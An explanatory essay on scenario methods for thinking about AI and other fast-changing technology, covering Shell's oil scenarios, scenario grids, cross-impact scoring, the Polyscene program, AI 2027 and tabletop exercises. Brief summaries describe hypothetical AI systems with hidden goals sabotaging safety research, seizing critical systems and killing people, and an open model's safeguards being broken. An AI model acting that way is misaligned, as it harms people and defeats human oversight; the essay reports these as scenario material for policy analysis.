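# Using several speculative scenarios to think about rapid technological change

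## What scenarios are and why people use them for fast-changing technology

A scenario is a coherent account of how a possible future could come about, without the claim that it will. Governments, companies and armed forces write scenarios when a decision depends on events that nobody can predict. They usually write several different ones, which together are called a scenario set. In recent years, more researchers have applied the method to artificial intelligence (AI). In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of computing papers and found 59 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. About two a year appeared up to 2020, compared with 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Of the 59 papers, 21 dealt mainly with AI.

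The American analysts Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave an early and influential definition of a scenario. Muehlhauser (2017) counts their 1967 book *The Year 2000* among the most famous products of professional futurism. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), they defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events constructed to draw attention to causal processes (how one development brings about the next) and decision points (moments when somebody could choose differently and change what follows). By this definition, "machines do most office work in 2035" is not yet a scenario, because it gives an end state without the events that lead to it. In practice, people use the word more loosely. *Defining scenario* (2018), an article in a futures journal, describes considerable confusion among scholars about what the word means and traces the complaint back to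 at least 1991.

Scenarios are easy to confuse with forecasts, plans and sensitivity tests. A forecast states how likely an event or value is, and anyone can score it once the outcome is known. "There is a 30 per cent chance that driverless taxis will operate in Leeds by the end of 2028" is a forecast. A scenario about the same taxis would describe how they came to be licensed, who objected and what happened to the bus routes, and it need not include a number. A plan sets out what one actor intends to do, whereas most of a scenario lies outside that actor's control. In a sensitivity test, an analyst changes an input to a model, holds the rest fixed and records the result. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, thought that most so-called scenarios were little more than sensitivity tests. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) gives the example of an oil price of either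 $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. Wack called such pairs "first-generation" scenarios and found that managers could not use them, because the bare alternatives gave them no basis for judgement.

Writers on the future also distinguish possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. A possible future is one that nothing in nature forbids, such as every court in the world replacing its human interpreters with software next year. A plausible future is one that could happen given what people know. It is plausible that one country will make this change for minor hearings within five years, because the software exists and courts want to save money. Abdelwahed and colleagues stress that plausible does not mean likely. Calling the change probable requires a further judgement about its chances. A preferred future is one that somebody wants, and an interpreters' union and a finance ministry may want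 different ones.

Barnett and colleagues adopt a related division of scenarios into three types. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen and are close to forecasts. Exploratory scenarios start from the present and work forward to what can happen. The UK government's AI scenarios and *AI 2027*, a narrative with dated events, are both exploratory. Normative scenarios start from a desired end and work back to the steps needed to reach it.

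### Kahn, Shell and the oil crisis

SRI, a research institute that helped bring scenario planning into business, notes on its page *Scenario planning* the common view that the technique began with Kahn at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, during the Cold War. According to the encyclopedia article *Scenario planning*, Gaston Berger was developing normative scenarios for public policy in France at about the same time. Kahn analysed nuclear war, which offers almost no past cases to study, and this explains much of the method. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded in 1961, lists supplying artificial case histories where real ones are scarce as one use of scenarios. Its warning that scenarios may be of little or no help with possibilities they leave out still applies.

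Kahn's work prompted Shell to try the technique. The company had been planning six years ahead on the assumption that the oil business would keep growing as before, but in the late 1960s its long-range studies began to give it reason to doubt this. According to Wack, his team then examined how much oil each exporting country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. They concluded that no country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the revenue. Saudi Arabia, with vast reserves and a small population, would soon earn more than it could spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground just as importing countries wanted more of it.

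In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil ran short and prices rose steeply. In the B family, there was enough oil. The planners thought the A family was more likely and wrote the B family largely to show managers what they would have to believe to expect business as usual. One B scenario required what the team called three miracles: huge oil discoveries everywhere at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves to meet consumers' demand, and no accidents that would require spare capacity.

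War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and Arab producers imposed an oil embargo. In a book marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) presents this as a triumph, saying its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it," but the participants' own accounts support a narrower claim. The planners foresaw that producers would gain the upper hand in the 1970s and would withhold oil for political reasons, without a physical shortage. They got the date wrong, since the A scenarios put the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement made in Tehran was due for renegotiation. As Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, the scenarios also dealt with producers' revenues and oil supply rather than a war.

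Shell's scenarios also underestimated the price rise. Jefferson (2022), an economist who joined Shell's scenario team in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario entitled "Energy Crisis". He had privately guessed $10 to $12 and says the actual rise was in line with his expectation. If so, Shell's highest price was only about half to three-fifths of the actual one.

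Wack is more candid than the anniversary book. He writes that by 1973 his team was certain the disruption would come but did not know when, how far prices would rise or how the various players would react. He concedes that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. Wack places "the Rapids", the team's name for the coming turbulence, among the 1973 scenarios, while his fellow insider Jefferson dates its introduction to a book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Both men wrote long afterwards, though Jefferson cites the scenario books by date and page. The historian Madureira credits Wack, his colleague Ted Newland and the American official James Akins with predictions that "almost succeeded", which seems about right.

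Scenarios also helped lead Shell into at least one bad investment. Its early scenario work pointed towards coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 the company bought half of a reactor business, Gulf General Atomics. According to Jefferson, Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought out Shell's share in 1981.

### What scenarios are meant to do

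An invented example shows the uses people claim for the method. An accountancy firm hires six trainees a year. The trainees draft tax returns, and senior staff check and sign them. One partner writes this scenario. During 2027, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) take over nearly all the drafting. Clients notice and press for lower fees. The professional body still requires a qualified accountant to sign every return, so work piles up on the senior staff. The firm runs short of money and stops hiring trainees. In 2032, several senior staff retire, and nobody has been trained to replace them.

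Writing this scenario down shows the partners that they had always treated drafting as a cost, when it also pays for training. It also shows how developments interact. Cheap drafting alone would have been good for the firm, and the signature rule alone was harmless for decades, but together they move the bottleneck to the people who take longest to train. The scenario also raises questions that people can forecast, such as whether the professional body will relax the signature rule before 2030, and what share of returns an agent will complete without correction in the firm's own trial next spring. Finally, the partners can rehearse a decision before they have to make it, by asking whether they would keep hiring three trainees a year in 2028 with fees falling, and what they would cut to afford it. Whether such rehearsal improves judgement has to be tested by experiment, and the evidence is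 mixed.

Turning a scenario's story into questions matters because forecasts alone often don't help decision makers choose what to do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, observe that an official who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions instead, which ask how the expected course of AI would differ under one policy or another. Scenarios are a natural source of such questions because their decision points are where a policy could matter.

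### Why fast change invites several scenarios

Experience is the usual guide to policy, and it works best when the future resembles the past. Kahn and Wiener opened their essay in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) by remarking that the pace of technical and social change had made experience less relevant. They started from a "surprise-free" projection, which extends current trends and seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. They thought that anyone who had made such a projection in 1900 would probably have missed most of what mattered by 1933, including the First World War, the fall of five dynasties and the Great Depression.

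Wack likewise complained that economic forecasts do well while the world stays the same but fail when people need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

Forecasters disagree about AI. Sarma and colleagues collected estimates that were current in early 2026. Language models drafted most of their report, and RAND researchers checked and revised it. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people across a wide range of fields, but not all the forecasts it compares use that definition.

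| Who is forecasting | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Some forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories | Arrival of AGI | One to four years from early 2026 |
| Prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power | Arrival of AGI, under varying definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
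| The same survey | Full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines | Median 2116 |

The last two rows are 69 years apart, though both come from one survey held in 2023, which is a long time ago in this field. Part of that gap is real, since a machine being able to do a job is different from the economy having handed the job over. Part of it may come from the wording, because Sarma and colleagues note that a change of framing can move answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The estimates are also unstable. The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey held only a year before, and the estimate for full automation was 48 years earlier.

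Someone setting a school curriculum or choosing where to build a power station cannot take a date from this table, and averaging the rows would make no sense because they refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to build scenarios and preparing for several of them, much as defence planners prepare for an invasion without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### Some probability terms

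People who prepare for several futures still have to consider how likely each one is, and they need a few ideas from probability to do so. The example below uses the accountancy firm again, with invented numbers.

Suppose the partners ask when agents will take over the drafting. They give 30 per cent to "by the end of 2027", 45 per cent to "between 2028 and 2030" and 25 per cent to "later or never". Exactly one of these outcomes will come true, so the percentages must add up to 100. Scenarios seldom have this property unless they are designed to. A scenario about cheap agents and one about strict professional rules could both come true, or neither could. If the partners want percentages that add up to 100, they must define the scenarios so that no two can both come true, and add a "none of these" scenario to cover all other futures.

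A conditional probability is the probability of one event if another holds. The partners think that if agents take over by the end of 2027, there is a 50 per cent chance that the signature rule will still stand in 2032, because the pressure to drop it will be strong. If agents do not take over by then, they put the chance at 90 per cent. The probability of an early takeover with the rule still standing is therefore

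0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15 per cent.

The overall chance that the rule survives is 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.78. A partner who multiplied 0.30 by 0.78 would get about 23 per cent for the combination, which is too high because it leaves out the takeover's effect on the rule.

The next event in the story is that the firm stops hiring trainees. The partners see a 60 per cent chance of this if the first two events happen, so the probability of all three falls to 9 per cent. By the conjunction rule, a combination of events can never be more probable than any one of them. The added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written.

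Shell's three-miracles scenario was an example of this. The company's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 per cent chance of yielding the reserves that the scenario required. With five provinces and independent results, the chance of success in all five would be 0.3 to the fifth power, or about a quarter of one per cent. A connection between the results, such as a new drilling technique that worked everywhere, would raise that chance, but never above 30 per cent.

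## Building a set of scenarios from the main uncertainties

The accountancy firm's partners could write many stories besides the one in which cheap drafting leaves nobody trained to sign returns. Most planning teams choose their stories based on the critical uncertainties, the factors that matter greatly to the question and whose outcome nobody knows. Methods differ in how many of these factors they can handle and in how teams choose which combinations to turn into stories.

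### Crossing two uncertainties

The most familiar method uses two key uncertainties. The planner draws them as crossing lines, and each of the four quadrants becomes a different future. O'Reilly, a technology publisher that has often used scenarios, describes this method in the article *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*.

The partners would begin with a question tied to a decision and a date: how many trainees should the firm hire each year until 2032? Next they would list everything that could change the answer. The list would include the senior staff's retirement dates, but the partners already know these, so they would be the same in every scenario. Office rents are hard to predict but would barely affect hiring, so the partners would set them aside. From what remains, they would pick the two uncertainties that matter most to them, perhaps whether AI agents can draft returns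 without errors and whether the professional body keeps its signature rule. They would define two outcomes for each, clear enough that anyone could tell in 2032 which had happened, and combine them into four scenarios.

| | The signature rule stands | The professional body drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agents draft without errors | Returns pile up for the few people allowed to sign them, and nobody is learning to replace them | Clients file their own returns with cheap software, and the firm lives on advice |
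| Agents still make errors | Trainees draft with AI help, much as they do now | Unqualified rivals undercut the firm until tax penalties drive some clients back |

Each box describes only an end state, so the partners still have to write the events that lead there from today, and then ask the hiring question within each story. If agents are reliable, hiring no trainees would save money if the rule is dropped but ruin the firm if it stays. Partners who had thought only about the technology might have missed how much the decision depends on the rule.

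Published sets of AI scenarios often take this form. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) combines two uncertainties, advances in AI and the development of workers' talent, to produce four scenarios for 2030. In the first, called Supercharged Progress, AI breakthroughs come rapidly and the workforce is ready to use them.

The method works badly when the two axes are strongly correlated. Suppose the partners had chosen the level of fees as their second axis. Fees depend heavily on how well agents draft, because clients who see a machine do the work in minutes will ask to pay less. Good agents with low fees and poor agents with high fees are both plausible, but the other two combinations are hard to justify, so the partners would have about two distinct scenarios instead of four. Some correlation is harmless. The partners expect an early takeover by agents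 to weaken the signature rule, but either outcome for the rule would still be plausible, so it is a useful axis.

A pair of axes can also leave out the most important factor. In all four scenarios, people still need somebody to prepare their tax returns. If the tax authority starts calculating most people's tax from data that banks and employers send it, the firm loses its drafting work whether or not agents are reliable, and the signature rule rarely applies.

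Hagens (2026), in *Four Variables Shaping the Coming Decades*, describes this problem in a grid he had used for years. Its axes are whether the world economy grows or contracts and whether it stays near ecological limits. He writes that the grid hides important differences, since two people who both expect contraction may imagine quite different governments and living conditions. He therefore adds three more grids, for power, geopolitics and the Earth's natural systems. Each grid has four boxes, so combining them freely would give 256 futures.

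*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, places its scenarios on two axes: how fast AI progresses and whether one actor dominates its development. In the Plateau scenario, progress is gradual and many actors share in it. Plateau has two endings in the same quadrant, so knowing the quadrant isn't enough to tell which future to prepare for. In one ending, a giant training run disappoints, investors leave and AI settles into useful everyday tools. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival company soon releases a comparable model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that determine how it behaves. A research collective then breaks the model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

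### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis allows more than two uncertainties. A team gives each uncertainty a few possible outcomes and considers every combination. If each of *n* uncertainties has two outcomes, there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 8 for three uncertainties and 512 for nine.

To shorten the list, the team takes outcomes two at a time and asks whether both could hold in the same future. If not, it drops every combination that contains the pair. When every uncertainty has two outcomes, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations. There are 2*n*(*n* − 1) pairs to check, because there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to choose two uncertainties and four ways to pair their outcomes. Five uncertainties need 40 checks, so a team could just as well read through all 32 combinations. Nine need 144 checks for 512 combinations, and the saving grows quickly as more uncertainties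 are added.

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and civil servants, used this method in 2023. According to its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team combined the method with workshops, and more than 70 experts contributed. The team chose five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who owns it and has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. Each had two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. These became the scenarios in the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, published in April 2025.

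The first cut removed 19 combinations that failed a test of whether they could happen. The second cut, a vote by the experts, removed eight that had passed this test but that the experts found less useful than the five they kept. A policy that works in all five published scenarios could still fail in one of those eight.

In June 2026 the Office published a revised set. The team separated job losses from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. They also moved constraints on AI development out of the group with ownership and access and into capability, because constraints and capability were more directly correlated. This left six uncertainties, each with a scale from 1 to 5. The ends of the scales are relative to the present, and even a 1 on capability means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

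| AI capability by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has slowed, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, few jobs lost, most harms contained |
| | Open Frontier | Open models nearly match closed ones, and misuse is widespread |
| Progress has continued, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear |
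| | Transformation Economy | Firms adopt AI fast, many workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Progress has taken off, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Rival countries neglect safety, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The table contains only five of the 15,625 combinations that six five-point scales allow, which makes it hard to trace a result to its cause. In the only take-off scenario, very capable AI comes with poor security and weak international cooperation. A department whose plan fails there cannot tell which of the three caused the failure unless it writes a variant that changes only one. The Office also admits that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. Law, habit or restricted access could keep a very capable system out of most workplaces, but none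 of the five scenarios centres on that possibility.

The Centre for Future Generations worked with a larger grid between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 parameters that could affect important decisions about AI, and narrowed them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Some of the others, such as a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply, were causes of the core nine, and some were consequences. The Centre dropped job losses as a consequence because it thought they largely depended on how autonomous AI systems become. The British team kept job losses. In its revised set, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy assume roughly the same level of AI capability but have very different effects on employment. If that contrast is realistic, job losses depend on more than what AI can do.

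The Centre treated each of its nine parameters as something that either happens or does not, which gives 512 combinations. It then looked for pairs and triplets of outcomes to exclude. One exclusion shows why checking pairs may not be enough. It involves three outcomes:

- one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors;
- the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one;
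- there is no international agreement on AI safety.

Any two of these can hold together. With an agreement in place, for instance, the front-runner could be an international consortium. The three cannot all hold if the front-runner is American, because it would then have to be both more and less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. The Centre describes the American lead as at least a year when it explains this exclusion, but that would remove the conflict. Its table of definitions gives the lead as less than a year, which is the only version that fits the parameter's name, a "narrow" lead.

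Other exclusions rest on judgement. The Centre ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China in futures where AI has not automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority without the explosive gains such automation could bring. That prediction could be wrong, since the United States spent heavily on an atomic bomb before anyone knew one would work.

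The Centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the list had to stay manageable. (The formula printed beside this exclusion describes the opposite case, open models *with* failed safeguards, but this must be a slip because one of the Plateau endings depends on that case.) The remaining scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of probable futures. If open models cause trouble in many of them, this is partly because the Centre removed the futures in which they do not.

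The four exclusions that the Centre spells out would alone cut 512 combinations to 210. Most of the remaining work was grouping similar combinations. The team asked whether a change in one parameter really altered the story, and arrived at about ten archetypes. In the first drafts, an arms race ended in open conflict, but outside experts thought a long stand-off was also possible, so the Centre wrote both endings. It also wrote a new ending for another scenario in response to the emergence of competitive Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. The finished set, not all of which came from the grid, has five core scenarios with two endings each.

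### Scoring how outcomes push on one another

A consistency check shows only whether two outcomes can coexist. In cross-impact balance analysis, which Abdelwahed and colleagues trace to a 2006 paper by Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, analysts also score how strongly each outcome favours or hinders the others. They then keep the combinations of outcomes that agree with the scores.

The accountancy partners could do this for three uncertainties, with scores from −3 to +3. In the invented table below, a positive number means that the row's outcome makes the column's outcome more likely, and a negative number means that it makes it less likely.

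| If this holds | Agents draft without errors | The rule is dropped | Fees fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents draft without errors | – | 0 | +3 |
| Agents still make errors | – | −2 | −2 |
| The rule is dropped | +1 | – | +2 |
| The rule stands | 0 | – | −1 |
| Fees fall | +1 | −1 | – |
| Fees hold | −1 | 0 | – |

In the partners' original story, agents are reliable, the rule stands and fees fall. The influences on the agents total +1 (0 + 1), which favours reliable agents. Those on the rule total −1 (0 − 1), which favours keeping it, and those on fees total +2 (3 − 1), which favours a fall. All three totals match the story, so the combination passes.

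Suppose instead that the rule is removed while agents are reliable and fees fall. No two of these outcomes contradict each other, so a pairwise check would accept the combination. But the total for the rule is still −1, which favours keeping it, so the combination fails. Only two of the eight combinations pass. The second is the one in which agents make errors, the rule stays and fees hold steady.

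This result depends on small judgements. The partners scored the effect of falling fees on dropping the rule as −1 because they expect the professional body to defend its members' income. Somebody else might expect struggling firms to demand that the rule be dropped, and enter +1. The original story would then fail and the one without the rule would pass. A failed combination can also occur for a while, since a rule may be under pressure for years before anyone changes it. The method is most useful for showing a team which of its assumptions determine whether a story passes.

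### Searching for sequences of events

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances both produce end states, but not the events that lead to them. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues described in October 2026, searches for those events.

An analyst first lists the kinds of event that can happen, the conditions each one needs and the changes it causes. They also enter the starting situation, what each actor wants, what the organisation cares about and a budget, which in these studies is the maximum number of events in a story. The program searches the sequences that fit the budget and rejects any that break its rules. Each actor's move must further its aims, counter a move against it or prepare for a move that does either. Events must connect with one another, and no situation may contain a contradiction. By the end, something the organisation cares about must have changed,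 and the ending must differ from the one the organisation expects. When several sequences lead to the same ending, the program returns only one.

The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's problem in 1972. If a scenario can have at most three events, there are 14 possible sequences, including one in which nothing happens, and two remain. In the first, war breaks out in the Middle East, the United States resupplies its ally and the oil producers impose an embargo. In the second, the producers fall out and the importing country's economy grows. A war combined with a split among the producers does not appear because it would take four events.

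The larger of their two case studies concerns wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, each at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ or 32,768 combinations. The researchers wrote 65 kinds of event, from public statements to attacks, and took the starting situation mainly from news data up to 1 January 2021. With a limit of five events, Polyscene found eight endings, and across them five different pairs go to war. By 1 January 2026, three of those pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran with Ukraine and Russia with the United States, had not, and neither had any of the ten remaining pairs.

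Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars about once in 45 attempts. But the starting data already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all five of Polyscene's pairs were among them. An analyst who flagged all seven would also have caught every war, with four false alarms instead of two. The search improved on this rule by leaving out two pairs, Russia with Israel and China with the United States.

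The paths to war were less accurate than the endings. In the Russia–Ukraine scenario, Ukraine first appeals for support to Iran, which the starting data recorded as hostile to Ukraine. Russia then masses its forces, as it did in 2021, and attacks. In the Iran–United States scenario, Iran strikes first, whereas in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran then fired missiles at an American base. The budget also limited which wars could coincide. Russia and Ukraine were already at war when the United States and Iran fought, but this pair of wars first appears in the scenarios with a budget of seven.

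The second study examined how disruptions on four shipping routes could affect a company that depends on them. For the Suez Canal, Polyscene produced three endings: the canal closes, container lines divert their ships, or both. Lines did divert ships from December 2023, when attacks made the Red Sea dangerous, although in Polyscene's version the cause is a blockage that the authorities later clear. None of the endings included a factory stoppage, but in January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts or materials arrived late. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which exceeds the limit of five events. The researchers suggest that a higher limit could produce such stoppages, but with limits of six and seven the number of endings stayed at three.

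Polyscene can only return events that somebody has put into the model. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. The model had no railway, so its ships went by the Strait of Magellan. Polyscene also misses some outcomes because of its rule against expected endings. Before it searched for scenarios about the Strait of Hormuz, it had ruled out the ending in which nothing changes. By the start of 2026, the strait had stayed open and none of the three scenarios had come true.

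Both studies are also tests on known history. The researchers took care to use starting data from before 2021, and they excluded the March 2021 Suez Canal blockage from their count because they had used it to set a threshold. But they chose the countries, routes, events and budget in 2026, when they could know what had happened. They also counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, whereas their starting data required each side to use force at least 280 times in a week. They rightly present the comparison with history as an illustration rather than a separate test.

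### What makes a good set

The rules in Polyscene are strict versions of criteria that planners have long used. Abdelwahed and colleagues take many of these criteria from the scenario planner Ian Wilson. A scenario should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organisation believes. The scenarios in a set should differ in structure, rather than being variations on one base case.

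How relevant or challenging a scenario is depends on who reads it. The British scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government. This would be a strange omission in a forecast, but it suits departments that want to test their own policies in the scenarios. Challenge can conflict with plausibility, because people tend to dismiss as implausible whatever most contradicts their beliefs. Scenarios also become less challenging over time. One in which AI agents write most software would have challenged many readers in 2023 but would surprise few in 2026.

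How the scenarios should differ depends on the question they are meant to answer. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has four classes of scenario, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible. No two can be true for the same period and the same measure of progress, and together they cover nearly all possible speeds. This is a sensible set for somebody who wants to know how capable AI might be in 2030.

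*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also includes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change, and uses a model to work out what each would mean by 2030. AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point in the modest scenario, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the extreme one.

A single scale from slow to fast leaves out futures that are fast in one respect and slow in another. O'Reilly contrasts a future in which AI transforms the economy within the decade with one in which it spreads slowly, like earlier technologies, but doubts that this is the most useful way to divide the possibilities. AI might become very general at coding and writing while remaining an ordinary tool for physical work. The speed of change also doesn't determine who gains from it. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would both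 fall into the OECD's class of continuing progress, yet a labour ministry would need different plans for each.

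## Writing one detailed path from the present to a future

Authors can write a single narrative path, which is one scenario in the form of a dated sequence of events, instead of a set of scenarios. They write the first period, treat it as settled, ask what each actor would do next and write the following period from the answers. The accountancy partner whose story begins with agents taking over the drafting in 2027 would first have to decide when clients notice, how far fees fall and what the professional body announces that year. The partner would then move on to 2028, with the firm's lower income as a given.

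*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to describe how AI far better than people at every cognitive task could arrive within three years. Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. His team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on extrapolated trends, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis.

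The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads its rivals by three to nine months. By early 2027, its AI systems can do nearly all of its coding, and China has stolen the leading model's weights. Over the rest of the year, AI systems build better successors faster and faster. Staff see signs that the systems have goals of their own and are sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company managers then votes on whether to slow down.

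The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development, governments and businesses hand more and more decisions to the AI systems, and in 2030 the systems kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems do what people want. The team finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show how things could also go well from roughly the same starting point.

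### What dates and numbers force authors to settle

A writer who puts dates on a claim like "AI will speed up AI research and set off an international race" has to decide how far ahead the leader is, how long a pause would last, and whether the lead would survive it. In AI 2027, the theft leaves China only a few months behind, so the committee has only that long to work on safety, and whatever the engineers try must work in that time.

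Eli Lifland, a co-author, told Daniel Filan (2026) in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a good ending with a longer pause, but could not make the international politics believable. That failure is useful to know about, though it may partly reflect the limits of a few people's imagination.

Sometimes the author has to choose an answer when nobody knows the right one. The team listed several hypotheses about what goals an advanced AI would end up with and picked one for the story. In that hypothesis, the systems come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources, for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving it a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

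A detailed scenario also lets readers correct particular claims. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, goes through the story almost month by month. It gives the views of one researcher, who does not speak for the whole institute. Two of the researcher's objections would not have come up in a discussion of "an international race". The researcher objects to the story's single front-runner, expecting rival laboratories to be less than two months behind, and thinks China would rather steal ideas for better algorithms than use its spies to steal a model's weights.

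The more closely the events depend on one another, the harder they are to revise. Lifland says the team could adjust the figures for computing power late in the project, but that moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. His co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The dates in a long narrative may therefore lag behind its authors' current estimates.

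A writer who always chooses the most likely next step also produces a path with too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. The writer would never include it, because in any single month it probably won't happen. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises, though any particular one would have been unlikely, and critics would have objected to it for that reason.

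### Acting out the decisions

A lone writer decides what every actor does and can easily give them all the same view of events. Tabletop exercises divide these decisions among several people. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a session advertised by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, uses a format from the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario. The exercise starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Participants play the company's leadership, its safety team, the US government, China, the press and the public, and work forward month by month.

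The accountancy partners could do the same in an afternoon. One of them, playing the professional body, might announce that the signature rule will stay but that software companies may now employ accountants to sign returns. The other partners had assumed the rule would either protect them or disappear. Now it survives but protects their competitors, and they have to respond before they can dismiss the possibility.

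Several research organisations run such games. RAND reports in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations with policymakers, industry leaders and academics. *Intelligence Rising*, from CSER, a risk research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes a role-playing game in which decision-makers can test their assumptions about AI. The essay *Rehearsing the future* says tabletop exercises give participants practice in making judgements under time pressure and show them how adversaries and allies see a problem. These descriptions all come from people who run or promote such exercises.

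A game is more useful for finding possible moves than for estimating how likely they are. Someone playing the Chinese leadership for an afternoon has neither its information nor its fears, and the designers choose the starting scenario. If 15 of 25 sessions ended in a race, that would not show that the real chance of a race was 60 per cent, because every session would have started from much the same premises.

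### Working towards a desired future

Kokotajlo and his colleagues aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027*. In July 2026, largely the same group released a second long narrative, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, and called it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In its story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task). All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and progress continues slowly. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 under the plan, and Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in their launch post that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

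This has much in common with a normative scenario. Suppose the desired end is that several countries reach superintelligence together, without racing. Each country must then be able to see what the others are doing, so that none can pull ahead in secret. That requires inspections, which governments have to agree to before a race is out of control. After reasoning back to the present, the author writes the story forwards and looks for steps that nobody would believe.

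The group calls this second stage "scenario scrutiny". *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The accountancy firm can apply this test to the modest goal of having enough qualified signatories when the senior staff retire in 2032. If training takes four years, the replacements must start in 2028, when fees are falling fastest. A plan to train them is therefore incomplete until the partners specify which year's money will pay for it.

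*AI 2040* recommends that its plan be adopted, and it presents the effects of adoption as predictions. Because these predictions are conditional, a reader can accept them all and still think the plan is unlikely to be adopted. For example, one reader of the launch post objected that the story seems to assume political leaders will see superintelligence and rivalry with China as one problem by 2028. He thought an American government that alarmed might simply take over the AI companies.

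The two parts are also harder to separate than they look. Governments that signed such a deal in 2029 would presumably fear superintelligence, so they would enforce the deal with some energy. The same treaty between two reluctant governments might have quite different effects, so the predictions apply mainly to a world already favourable to the plan.

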